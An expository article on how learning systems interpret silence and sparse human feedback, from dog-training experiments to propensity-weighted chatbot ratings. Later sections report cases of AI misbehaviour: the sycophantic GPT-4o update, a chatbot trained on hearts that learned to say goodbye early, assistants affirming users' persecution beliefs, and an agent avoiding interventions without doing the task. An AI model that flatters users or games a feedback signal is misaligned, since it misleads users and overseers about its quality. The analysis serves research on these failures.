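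The usual approach was to code a reward as +1, a punishment as −1 and silence as 0, and have the agent seek the highest average. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out that the zero is ambiguous, since it is better than a punishment but worse than a reward. Suppose the agent is a dog that runs left when a rat comes from the top, and a trainer who only gives rewards does nothing. Left then scores zero, the same as the three directions the dog has not tried, so the dog cannot tell from the scores that it should try another direction.

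Many trainers of real dogs give a treat for good behaviour and withhold it otherwise, so a missing treat serves as the correction. When a trainer only scolds, the absence of scolding signals approval.

### When silence is evidence

In Loftin's model, the trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. A trainer who thinks the action was correct stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise gives a reward. One who thinks it was incorrect stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise punishes. Silence can therefore follow a correct action in two ways, depending on whether the trainer judged it rightly, and the same goes for an incorrect action:

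$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^+ + \varepsilon\,\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\,\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^-$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$(1-2\varepsilon)(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Silence is uninformative exactly when this difference is zero, which happens if $\mu^+ = \mu^-$ (the trainer is equally likely to stay silent whatever they think of the action) or $\varepsilon = 1/2$ (their judgement is no better than a coin toss). When $\mu^+ = \mu^-$, the silent moments are ignorable in the statistical sense. Otherwise, the verdicts are missing not at random.

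Take a trainer who makes few mistakes and mainly gives rewards, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$. Silence follows a correct action with probability $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.14$ and an incorrect one with probability $0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.86$. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.14}{0.5 \times 0.14 + 0.5 \times 0.86} = 0.14$$

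If we swap the two silence rates, the trainer mainly punishes, and silence implies an 86% chance that the action was correct.

| Trainer's strategy | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action | Chance the action was correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mainly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 14% |
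| Mainly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Mostly silent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The dog's first guess among four directions has a 25% chance of being right. The chance that it was right falls to 5% if the trainer who mainly rewards stays silent, and rises to 67% if the one who mainly punishes stays silent.

A button press is stronger evidence than silence. If the trainer's error rate is 5%, a reward is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, so it raises the probability that the action was correct from 50% to 95%. This ratio depends only on the error rate, so a learner can interpret a reward without knowing the trainer's strategy, which it would need to know to interpret silence.

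### Two ways to use the model

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced two algorithms based on this model. The first, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), needs $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ as inputs. For each rat position, it starts by giving each direction a 25% probability, and the dog runs in the most probable direction. After each action, SABL uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities based on the trainer's reward, punishment or lack of response.

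The second algorithm, I-SABL, infers the strategy during training. Suppose the dog runs left three times when a rat appears at the top, and the trainer does nothing. Then it runs up and gets a reward. "Up" is now probably correct, so the three silences probably followed mistakes, which suggests that this trainer mainly gives rewards. The algorithm can use that when the trainer stays silent about a rat somewhere else. It alternates between estimating the strategy from its current guess at the right directions and revising the guess in light of the strategy, until the guess stops changing. For each rat position it picks the direction with the highest value of

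$$\alpha\,(\text{rewards} - \text{punishments}) + \beta \times \text{silences}$$

where the counts are for that direction. The weight $\alpha$ is positive, while $\beta$ is negative for a trainer who mainly rewards and positive for one who mainly punishes. For the trainer in the worked example, who mainly rewards, a silence counts against a direction about 60% as much as a punishment does.

### How much the algorithms helped

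In a first study with volunteers, the researchers compared SABL with two numeric learners, one that ignored silence and one that scored it as zero. SABL learned all 12 directions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the numeric learners. This gain can't have come from interpreting silence, because the researchers had set $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ to the same value, which made SABL ignore silence too. Among other differences, SABL counted only the last button press after each action, so trainers could correct a mistake, while the numeric learners added up every press.

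The second study did test silence, by comparing I-SABL with that same version of SABL. I-SABL learned all 12 directions in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two were about equally fast at learning half or three quarters of the directions, and I-SABL was faster only after that. This is expected, because I-SABL needs some explicit rewards or punishments before it can work out what the trainer's silences mean.

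SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the second study's larger share of dog trainers, who were more inclined to withhold punishment. The rates therefore can't be compared across studies, and nobody tested I-SABL directly against the numeric learners.

Only 71 of the 126 volunteers in the first study and 26 of the 43 in the second completed training with at least one dog, and the researchers left out sessions that the trainer had not formally ended. If people tended to give up on the dogs that learned worst, the published rates are too high for every algorithm, and probably most inflated for the weaker ones.

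A test with simulated trainers shows what happens when the learner has the wrong strategy. On a 15-by-15 grid, the learner had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted. The table gives the average number of steps it needed.

| Simulated trainer | Strategy inferred | Told the right strategy | Silence ignored | Told the opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | 69 | 65 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
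| Mainly punishes | 76 | 51 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time, but misreading it usually prevented the learner from succeeding. Inferring the trainer's strategy did not slow learning even with a balanced trainer, where I-SABL took 44 steps and SABL took 47. With a trainer who mainly punished, I-SABL needed about 15 button presses, compared with 37 for the learner that ignored silence. These conditions favoured the algorithms, though, because the simulated trainers followed the model that the algorithms assume.

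### Strategies differ between groups

The researchers sorted each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the incorrect ones. After the volunteer studies, they recruited paid workers on Mechanical Turk and sometimes replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow.

| Trainers and agent | Balanced | Mainly rewarded | Mainly punished | Mostly silent |
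|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, dog | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk, dog | 151 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanical Turk, robot | 188 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| Mechanical Turk, snake | 64 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk, arrow | 43 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Volunteers mainly rewarded the dog in 125 of 227 sessions (55%), while Mechanical Turk workers did so in 25 of 178 (14%). Some volunteers came from a Facebook group about training dogs with rewards or from a Japanese dog forum. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on rewards. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a 25-cent bonus if the dog learned at least 90% of the task, which gave them a reason to respond to everything.

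The Mechanical Turk figures also leave out sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task. This rule was meant to exclude people who did the minimum for their pay, but it may also have removed some people who mainly gave rewards and used software that ignored their silences.

The agent's appearance made no significant difference. People relied mainly on rewards in 24% of sessions where the dog cried out after a punishment, compared with 10% to 14% of sessions without the cry. That difference could be due to chance, but it would make sense if people disliked hurting the dog.

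A trainer in the "balanced" column may still have informative silences. For example, a trainer might stay silent after 5% of the actions they judge correct and 45% of those they judge incorrect ($\mu^+ = 0.05$ and $\mu^- = 0.45$). This trainer responds to most actions of both kinds and so counts as balanced. With an error rate of 5%, they stay silent after 7% of correct actions and 43% of incorrect ones. If an action was equally likely beforehand to be correct or incorrect, silence lowers the chance that it was correct to 14%, the same as for the trainer who mainly rewards. The evidence in each silence depends on the ratio between the two rates, so a developer who only checks whether trainers respond most of the time could miss it.

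### Trainers who change as the agent learns

Both algorithms assume that a trainer keeps to one strategy. In the first volunteer study, most did, but ten of the 64 sessions that began mainly with rewards ended with balanced feedback. Some trainers described more complicated plans. One ignored mistakes throughout but, as the dog improved, "implemented random reward for correct responses". This trainer's silence indicated a mistake at the start, but by the end it could follow either a mistake or a success.

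Tapering off rewards in this way could make a learner abandon what it has learned. Suppose a trainer stays silent at the rates in the worked example, and the learner treats those rates as fixed. One reward raises the learner's probability for a direction from 50% to 95%. If the trainer then stops rewarding that direction because the dog has clearly learned it, the first silence lowers the probability to 76% and the second to 33%. I-SABL would partly adjust, because silence after clearly correct actions raises its estimate of $\mu^+$. But it fits one strategy to the whole session, so it would also give less weight to the early silences that did follow mistakes.

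MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), who included Loftin and most of his earlier co-authors, challenged Loftin's model more directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Mechanical Turk workers watched a virtual dog walk to a goal and rated each step from −50 to 50, where zero meant doing nothing. On its third walk the dog always took a safe but slightly roundabout route. The first step of this route got an average of +9.8 if the first two walks had been bad, −18.3 if they had followed the same route, and −10.8 if they had followed the best route. The trainers were judging whether the dog had improved, whereas Loftin's model assumes they compare each action with a fixed target.

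MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is what it can expect from its usual behaviour $\pi$. Suppose the best route is worth 10 points, a roundabout route 6 and a route across forbidden squares 0. The roundabout route has an advantage of +6 for a dog that usually crosses the forbidden squares, but −4 for a dog that usually takes the best route. The best route's advantage starts at +10 and shrinks to zero by the time the dog always takes it.

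A trainer's silence can mean that the action was right and the agent no longer needs to be told. The COACH algorithm leaves behaviour unchanged when the trainer does nothing, so giving less feedback over time does no harm. But it also learns nothing from a trainer who stays silent after mistakes. With COACH, a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, though the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm used feedback.

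The researchers note that fatigue could also explain why trainers give less feedback over time. Trainers press the buttons less when they are tired as well as when they are satisfied, so a drop in feedback doesn't necessarily mean the agent has improved. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, accepts the broader conclusion that the same action may receive different feedback depending on the agent's competence.

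### Telling teachers what silence will mean

A developer could agree with the trainer beforehand on what silence means, instead of inferring the trainer's strategy. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this with the video game Pac-Man in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. They showed 26 volunteers recordings of the game and asked them to press one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. The volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time.

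The teachers first judged Pac-Man's moves without being told what silence would mean. The researchers then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would treat silence as a sign that it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would treat silence as a sign that it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same moves again, shown in mirror image so that few teachers would recognise them.

An agent then learned the game by trial and error, using the teachers' verdicts to guide its choices. The software gave each verdict a 70% chance of being right, so one "correct" raised the probability that a move was good from 50% to 70%, and two raised it to 84%. The table shows the average score over 1,000 games, in which a win added 500 points and a death subtracted 500.

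| Source of the verdicts | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People given no rule about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, which knew only one way to win and criticised moves that were part of other ways of winning. Telling people that silence meant "bad" made little difference, but telling them it meant "good" removed much of the benefit of having a human teacher on the first board and most of it on the second.

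The instructions may explain this, because they also changed what the keys meant. Teachers in the "silence means good" group were told to press the "bad" key whenever Pac-Man "could have done better", so they could mark down a decent move if a better one existed. The other group was told to save that key for serious mistakes. The researchers tested interpretations of silence separately, so these scores appear to come from the key presses alone. If so, they also left out the approval that the first group expressed through silence. Every teacher worked first without a rule and then with one, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results.

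Cederborg and colleagues then took the verdicts people had given without any rule and varied how the software interpreted the silences. Counting silence as "good" worked best on both boards. It even beat counting silence as "bad" when the teachers had been told it meant "bad".

The recordings contained mostly sensible play, and the agent did significantly better when the researchers replaced all the verdicts with "good" than when they replaced them all with "bad". Counting silence as "good" may therefore have helped simply by encouraging the agent to copy the recorded player, so its benefit doesn't show that the teachers meant their silence as approval. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and say the idea needs testing on tasks where good moves are less common.

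The result is therefore compatible with the behavior of Loftin's volunteers, whose silences usually followed mistakes. Suppose 80% of moves are good and teachers are twice as likely to stay silent after a bad one. Silence then lowers the chance that a move was good from 80% to 67%, so "good" is still the better guess even though silence is evidence against it.

An agreement about what silence means also depends on the trainer being there. Suppose a trainer who mainly punishes, with the rates used earlier, is away from the screen half the time. Silence now follows 93% of correct actions and 57% of incorrect ones, so it implies a 62% chance that an action was correct instead of 86%. Absences also come in stretches. If the agent repeats a wrong action five times while the trainer is out of the room, a learner that counts each silence as separate approval will calculate odds of about 8,700 to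 1 that the action is right. Loftin's model has no term for an absent trainer, and this matters even more with chatbot users who move on without rating an answer.

### People who can take over from a robot

Recent research on silence mostly concerns people who watch a robot and can stop it or take the controls. It supports the claims that silence is informative and that its meaning varies from person to person. But these supervisors have no reward button, so their silence can only mean that they did not object. Also, none of the studies below repeats Loftin's comparison.

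Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, come closest to it. In their model, people take over when their own action would be sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do:

$$P(\text{take over}) = \Phi(\text{value of own action} - \text{expected value of robot's action} - c)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. If the person's action would be better by one unit and taking over is effortless, they step in 84% of the time. If taking over instead requires two units of effort, they step in only 16% of the time, so their silence is much weaker evidence that the robot is doing well.

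A robot arm trained with this model learned to fit a block through a hole, succeeding 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each, while other methods improved little. Some of those methods also used the silent periods, but they relied on rules of thumb rather than a model of why people hold back. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But the model assumes that people know what the robot is about to do, and it doesn't account for someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers.

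*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. A few seconds of silence from a novice may therefore be better evidence that the robot is doing well than the same silence from an expert. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's action only 52% to 70% of the time, so taking over was a sign of trouble but did not reliably show what the robot should have done.

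A supervisor who notices a mistake takes a moment to react and is silent until then. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that accounts for this delay by counting the moments just before a takeover as bad.

Even an attentive supervisor's silence may not be enough to teach an agent a task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft under a simulated supervisor that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether. A supervisor who steps in only when there is danger allows many other behaviours, including useless ones. If the supervisor had stopped every action that differed from the best one, avoiding stops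 would have been the same as doing the task.

Pronovost and colleagues improved the results by also having the agent stay close to its earlier behaviour, which already contained some information about how to land. The method barely helped when they built a starting behaviour that contained no information beyond the stops.

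## Chatbot users who rarely press thumbs up or thumbs down

Very few chatbot users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath an answer. They usually open the chatbot to get help, whereas people who train an agent with reward and punishment buttons are there to give feedback. Developers still use the clicks to estimate how well a chatbot works, to choose between versions of it and sometimes to train the next one.

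### How few answers get a rating

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of use of an internal coding assistant by 372 software developers at Google. The developers rated about 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%) contained a rating. The sample excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so these rates describe regular users.

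The general public may respond even less. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The figure may be low partly because giving a heart takes a long press on the message.

The few ratings are also unevenly spread. Hearts are concentrated in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give one as they say goodbye. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later, so hearts probably over-represent keen users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on training a conversational chatbot, adds that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give one only for the final answer. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down also differs considerably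 between uses such as romantic role-play and making images.

### What 800 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down can mean

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 chats and 80,000 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. The developer receives 800 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down, so satisfaction appears to be 50% when it is actually 80%. A correlation of only about −0.1 between being satisfied and leaving a rating is enough to produce this error, according to Meng's formula.

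A developer who knew the two response rates could correct the estimate. Dividing 800 by 1% gives 80,000 satisfied chats, and dividing 800 by 4% gives 20,000 dissatisfied ones, so the estimated share of satisfied chats returns to 80%.

The clicks don't reveal those propensities, however. If only half the chats satisfied their users and everyone rated 1.6% of the time, the developer would again receive 800 of each. To see what is missing, let $\theta$ be the share of satisfied chats, $a$ and $b$ the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings, and $U$ and $D$ the numbers of thumbs up and down. With $N$ chats, $U = N\theta a$ and $D = N(1-\theta)b$. Dividing one by the other gives

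$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \;=\; \frac{U}{D} \times \frac{b}{a}$$

The developer can count $U$ and $D$ but has to get $b/a$ from somewhere else. Every row below produces exactly the same clicks.

| Dissatisfied users rate, compared with satisfied ones | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Share of chats that satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 2.4% | 1.2% | 33% |
| Equally often | 1.6% | 1.6% | 50% |
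| Twice as often | 1.2% | 2.4% | 67% |
| Four times as often | 1.0% | 4.0% | 80% |
| Ten times as often | 0.9% | 8.8% | 91% |

The formula allows a comparison over time if $b/a$ stays constant. If a new version gets 1,000 thumbs up for every 800 down, the odds of satisfaction have risen by a quarter, whatever $b/a$ is. A satisfaction rate of 80% would have risen to 83%. But a new version can also change who clicks. A warmer tone might lead satisfied users to press thumbs up more often without satisfying any more users.

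### Weighting ratings by their propensity

Dividing by the propensity is called inverse-propensity weighting. A thumbs up that satisfied users give 1% of the time counts as 100 chats, and a thumbs down that dissatisfied users give 4% of the time counts as 25. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced the idea for surveys in 1952. It reached chatbots largely through recommender systems, which suggest films or songs and learn from ratings that people choose to give. Tobias Schnabel and colleagues applied it to these systems in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016).

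In practice, a developer usually estimates propensities, the probabilities that users will rate a chat, from recorded facts such as the chat's topic. Suppose half of 100,000 chats are about coding and half are casual. Users are satisfied with 60% of coding chats and 90% of casual chats. They rate 4% of coding chats and 1% of casual chats, whether or not they are satisfied. The developer gets 1,200 thumbs up and 800 down for coding, and 450 up and 50 down for casual chats, so 66% of all ratings are positive. Dividing each topic's thumbs up by its rating rate gives an estimated 30,000 satisfied coding chats and 45,000 satisfied casual chats, or 75% of all chats, which is the correct share.

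The result depends on getting the propensities right, and when they are very small, a handful of clicks can swing it. Doubly robust estimation, which James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao developed in 1994, adds a second safeguard. The developer also builds a model that predicts satisfaction for every chat, and uses the weighted ratings only to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat\theta \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat m_i + \frac{R_i}{\hat p_i}\,(Y_i - \hat m_i)\right]$$

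Here $\hat m_i$ is the predicted chance that chat $i$ satisfied its user, $\hat p_i$ is the estimated propensity, $R_i$ is 1 if the user rated the chat and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. The estimate is right, apart from sampling error, if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

| Predictions for coding and casual chats | Propensities for coding and casual chats | Estimate |
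|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 70% and 70% | Right: 4% and 1% | 75% |
| Right: 60% and 90% | Wrong: 2.5% and 2.5% | 75% |
| Wrong: 70% and 70% | Wrong: 2.5% and 2.5% | 66% |

In the top row, for example, the coding ratings contain 200 fewer thumbs up than the model predicted. Each coding rating stands for 25 chats, so the estimate falls by 5,000 satisfied chats. The casual ratings contain 100 more thumbs up than predicted, and each stands for 100 chats, so the estimate rises by 10,000. Together, the two corrections raise the estimate by 5,000 chats, or five points.

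Neither safeguard helps with the 800 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down, because these ratings are missing not at random. A model trained on the rated chats predicts 50% satisfaction, and the logs give a rating rate of 1.6%, so the formula returns 50%.

The two methods can also produce poor reward models. Wang and colleagues compared them with their own method on three public datasets, using simulated records of whether users copied a response. The table shows how much of the variation in people's true preferences each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect.

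| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every uncopied response as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The standard corrections barely helped, and sometimes hurt, because they still treated uncopied responses as disliked. A thumbs-down button would avoid that mistake. The gap between the methods was widest when simulated users copied only 10% of the responses they liked, which is far more often than real users press thumbs up.

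### Finding out what the clicks leave out

The most direct way to learn $b/a$ is to ask a random sample of users whether their chat satisfied them. If 1,000 answer and 800 say yes, satisfaction is 80%, give or take 2.5 points. By the formula, dissatisfied users then rate between 3.4 and 4.7 times as often as satisfied ones. The developer could use this ratio to correct the ordinary clicks for as long as users' habits stayed the same. This works only if nearly everyone in the sample answers, as with follow-up interviews in household surveys.

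The developer can also get the missing fact from a known benchmark. For example, experts could grade a random sample of chats, and the developer could compare their grades with the corrected estimate. But experts judge whether an answer was good, not whether the user liked it.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to work with less precise knowledge. They took 20,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored and counted those with at least 7 out of 10 as good, which was 62.5% of them. Their software grouped the prompts into 18 topics and discarded nearly half of the answers because their prompts didn't fit any topic well enough. Simulated users then gave honest ratings to some of the remaining answers. They rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, depending on the topic, and were up to ten times as likely to rate bad ones.

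The researchers fitted several hierarchical Bayesian models. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which describes the values that seem plausible before seeing the data. A hierarchical one treats topics as somewhat similar, so ratings from other topics can inform the estimates for a topic with few ratings. The fullest version estimates three values for each topic: the share of good answers, the rating rate for good answers and the rating rate for bad ones. Because each topic has only two useful counts, thumbs up and thumbs down, many combinations of these values fit the data equally well.

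| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs up | 26.2% | −36.3 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting by topic | 37.9% | −24.6 |
| Good and bad answers rated equally often within each topic | 36.4% | −26.1 |
| Different rates for good and bad, the same in every topic | 84.7% | +22.2 |
| One overall quality and two overall rates | 37.1% | −25.4 |
| Different rates in each topic, weak priors | 30.0% | −32.5 |
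| Different rates in each topic, informative priors | 54.8% | −7.7 |

The four Bayesian models with weak priors missed by 22 to 33 points. Under the informative priors, users rate roughly 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones, with a wide margin around each figure. These priors did not directly specify how many answers were good. With them, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points as the researchers varied the maximum bias from no bias to 30 to 1.

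The test was favourable because the priors were close to the truth from the start. The simulated users rated good answers 7% of the time on average and typically rated bad ones about three times as often. When the researchers made users equally likely to rate good and bad answers, the model with these priors had an error of 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw clicks. In 50 repetitions at the main setting, the model's 95% interval always contained the true figure, but it was typically 40 points wide.

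Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company set its priors from its dashboard by assuming that about half of all answers are good. The ratio $b/a$ is then roughly $D/U$. Substituting $D/U$ for $b/a$ in the formula above gives odds of exactly one, or 50% satisfaction, whatever the clicks were. They consider this harmless because the priors are wide, but wide priors only make the answer less certain. A small random survey would be much better.

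The experiment also shows that a model's fit to the clicks is a poor guide to the accuracy of its estimate. The model that assumed equal rating rates within each topic predicted the clicks almost as well as the one with informative priors, but its estimate was 26 points too low.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

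OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so the company thinks the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither explanation measures how much of the shift came from the ratings.

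OpenAI also relied partly on thumbs ratings when it decided to release the update. It gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. These results and most of the company's other tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

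In its explanation, the company describes what raters rewarded but doesn't say whether they differed from users who didn't rate. What raters reward and who chooses to rate are separate problems, but they can produce the same clicks. Suppose 100,000 chats get frank answers and another 100,000 get flattering ones. As before, satisfied users normally rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%.

| Answers | Chats that satisfied | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of thumbs up |
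|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 80% | 800 | 800 | 50% |
| Flattering, if it only makes satisfied users click twice as often | 80% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| Flattering, if more users really like it | 89% | 890 | 440 | 67% |

Weighting ratings by the correct propensities will remove flattery's advantage if flattery only makes people click more, but not if people prefer flattering answers. In that case, the advantage will remain even when everyone rates every answer, because a thumbs up shows that the user liked the answer, while the developer wanted to know whether it was accurate or good for the user. Such a rating is an altered response, in the terms used for other overseers, and no weighting can correct it.

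*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of people using Anthropic's model Claude, suggests that this matters beyond one faulty update. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or values or lead them to act against those values. In some of the worst, the assistant repeatedly agreed with a user who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Severe cases were rare, but conversations with more potential for such harm received higher approval ratings. Users chose whether to rate, so this could reflect which users give ratings, what they like or both.

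### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested more directly how such feedback affects training. They built a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, and labelled every message without one as zero, even if the user had liked it. They then trained versions of a language model with different weights on this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Finally, they randomly assigned Meta AI users to the different versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

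| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and when training gave hearts any weight, it asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts as they leave, so the model learned to say goodbye early.

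A developer could partly correct this kind of selection by weighting messages by their position in the conversation, which the logs record. Han and colleagues instead suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Weighting by position wouldn't fix their reward model's other faults. It sometimes penalised proper refusals, which people rarely reward, and was poor at telling true statements from false ones.

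It did predict clicks very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the goodbyes show why a high score is not enough reason to release a model.

*CharacterFlywheel* found similar problems and stopped using predicted thumbs as a direct reward. It kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses, which gives the model less opportunity to exploit the faults in those predictions.

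### Reading the next message instead

Many users who never press the buttons still react in their messages. They rephrase the request, correct the answer, say thank you or move on to the next task. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect positive or negative feeling in developers' messages. It found some in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many turns as had a rating. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a test sample. About seven in eight of the reactions it found were negative, perhaps because a developer has to complain to get a better answer but gains nothing by praising a good one.

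People often find such reactions hard to interpret. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about a study of ChatGPT conversations, reports that when people judged how well an exchange had gone, their agreement was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Training on users' follow-up messages can improve a model substantially under favourable conditions. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which paid workers described abstract shapes for a model to pick out. After each round of games, a copy of the original model read the workers' next messages and marked each of the model's moves as good or bad. The copy usually counted moving on to the next shape as approval. After several rounds of training on the moves marked as good, the model completed 82% of games, up from 31%. The workers shared a goal with the model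 and had a reason to continue until they reached it, which may not be true of ordinary users.

Results from ordinary conversations are disputed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, concluded that user feedback in these conversations is a noisy signal for training. They found negative reactions were common in later turns and positive ones were rare.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback helps models improve their answers and that automated judges overlook the improvement. They asked models to revise 1,000 answers from real chats, with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. When only the revision made with the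 complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge that hadn't seen the complaint preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

This is reasonable evidence that complaints contain information the models lack, but the exact figures are doubtful. Another AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human checkers was only 0.24 on the real chats, compared with 0.81 on answers the researchers had deliberately damaged. The judge also graded revisions by whether they addressed the complaint, which favours a model that was shown the complaint. The experiment tested corrections to single answers, so it doesn't show that training on complaints improves a model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard about half of the complaints because they expressed personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan pasta recipe, that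 shouldn't change the answer for everyone.

The hardest case is a user who leaves. About a third of the Google conversations ended after one request, with no further message to interpret. Chen and colleagues discarded the last move of every game for the same reason. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with the first answer, and half of those leave at once. A departure then raises the chance that the user was satisfied to 89% if a quarter of the dissatisfied users also leave, but lowers it to 73% if three quarters of them do. As with trainers who stay silent, the developer has to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave before inferring anything from a departure.

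A survey shown to a random sample of these users when they next open the program would miss those who never return, and they may be the least satisfied. In the Google data, developers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to use the assistant the following month.

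## Learning agents whose actions sometimes go unscored

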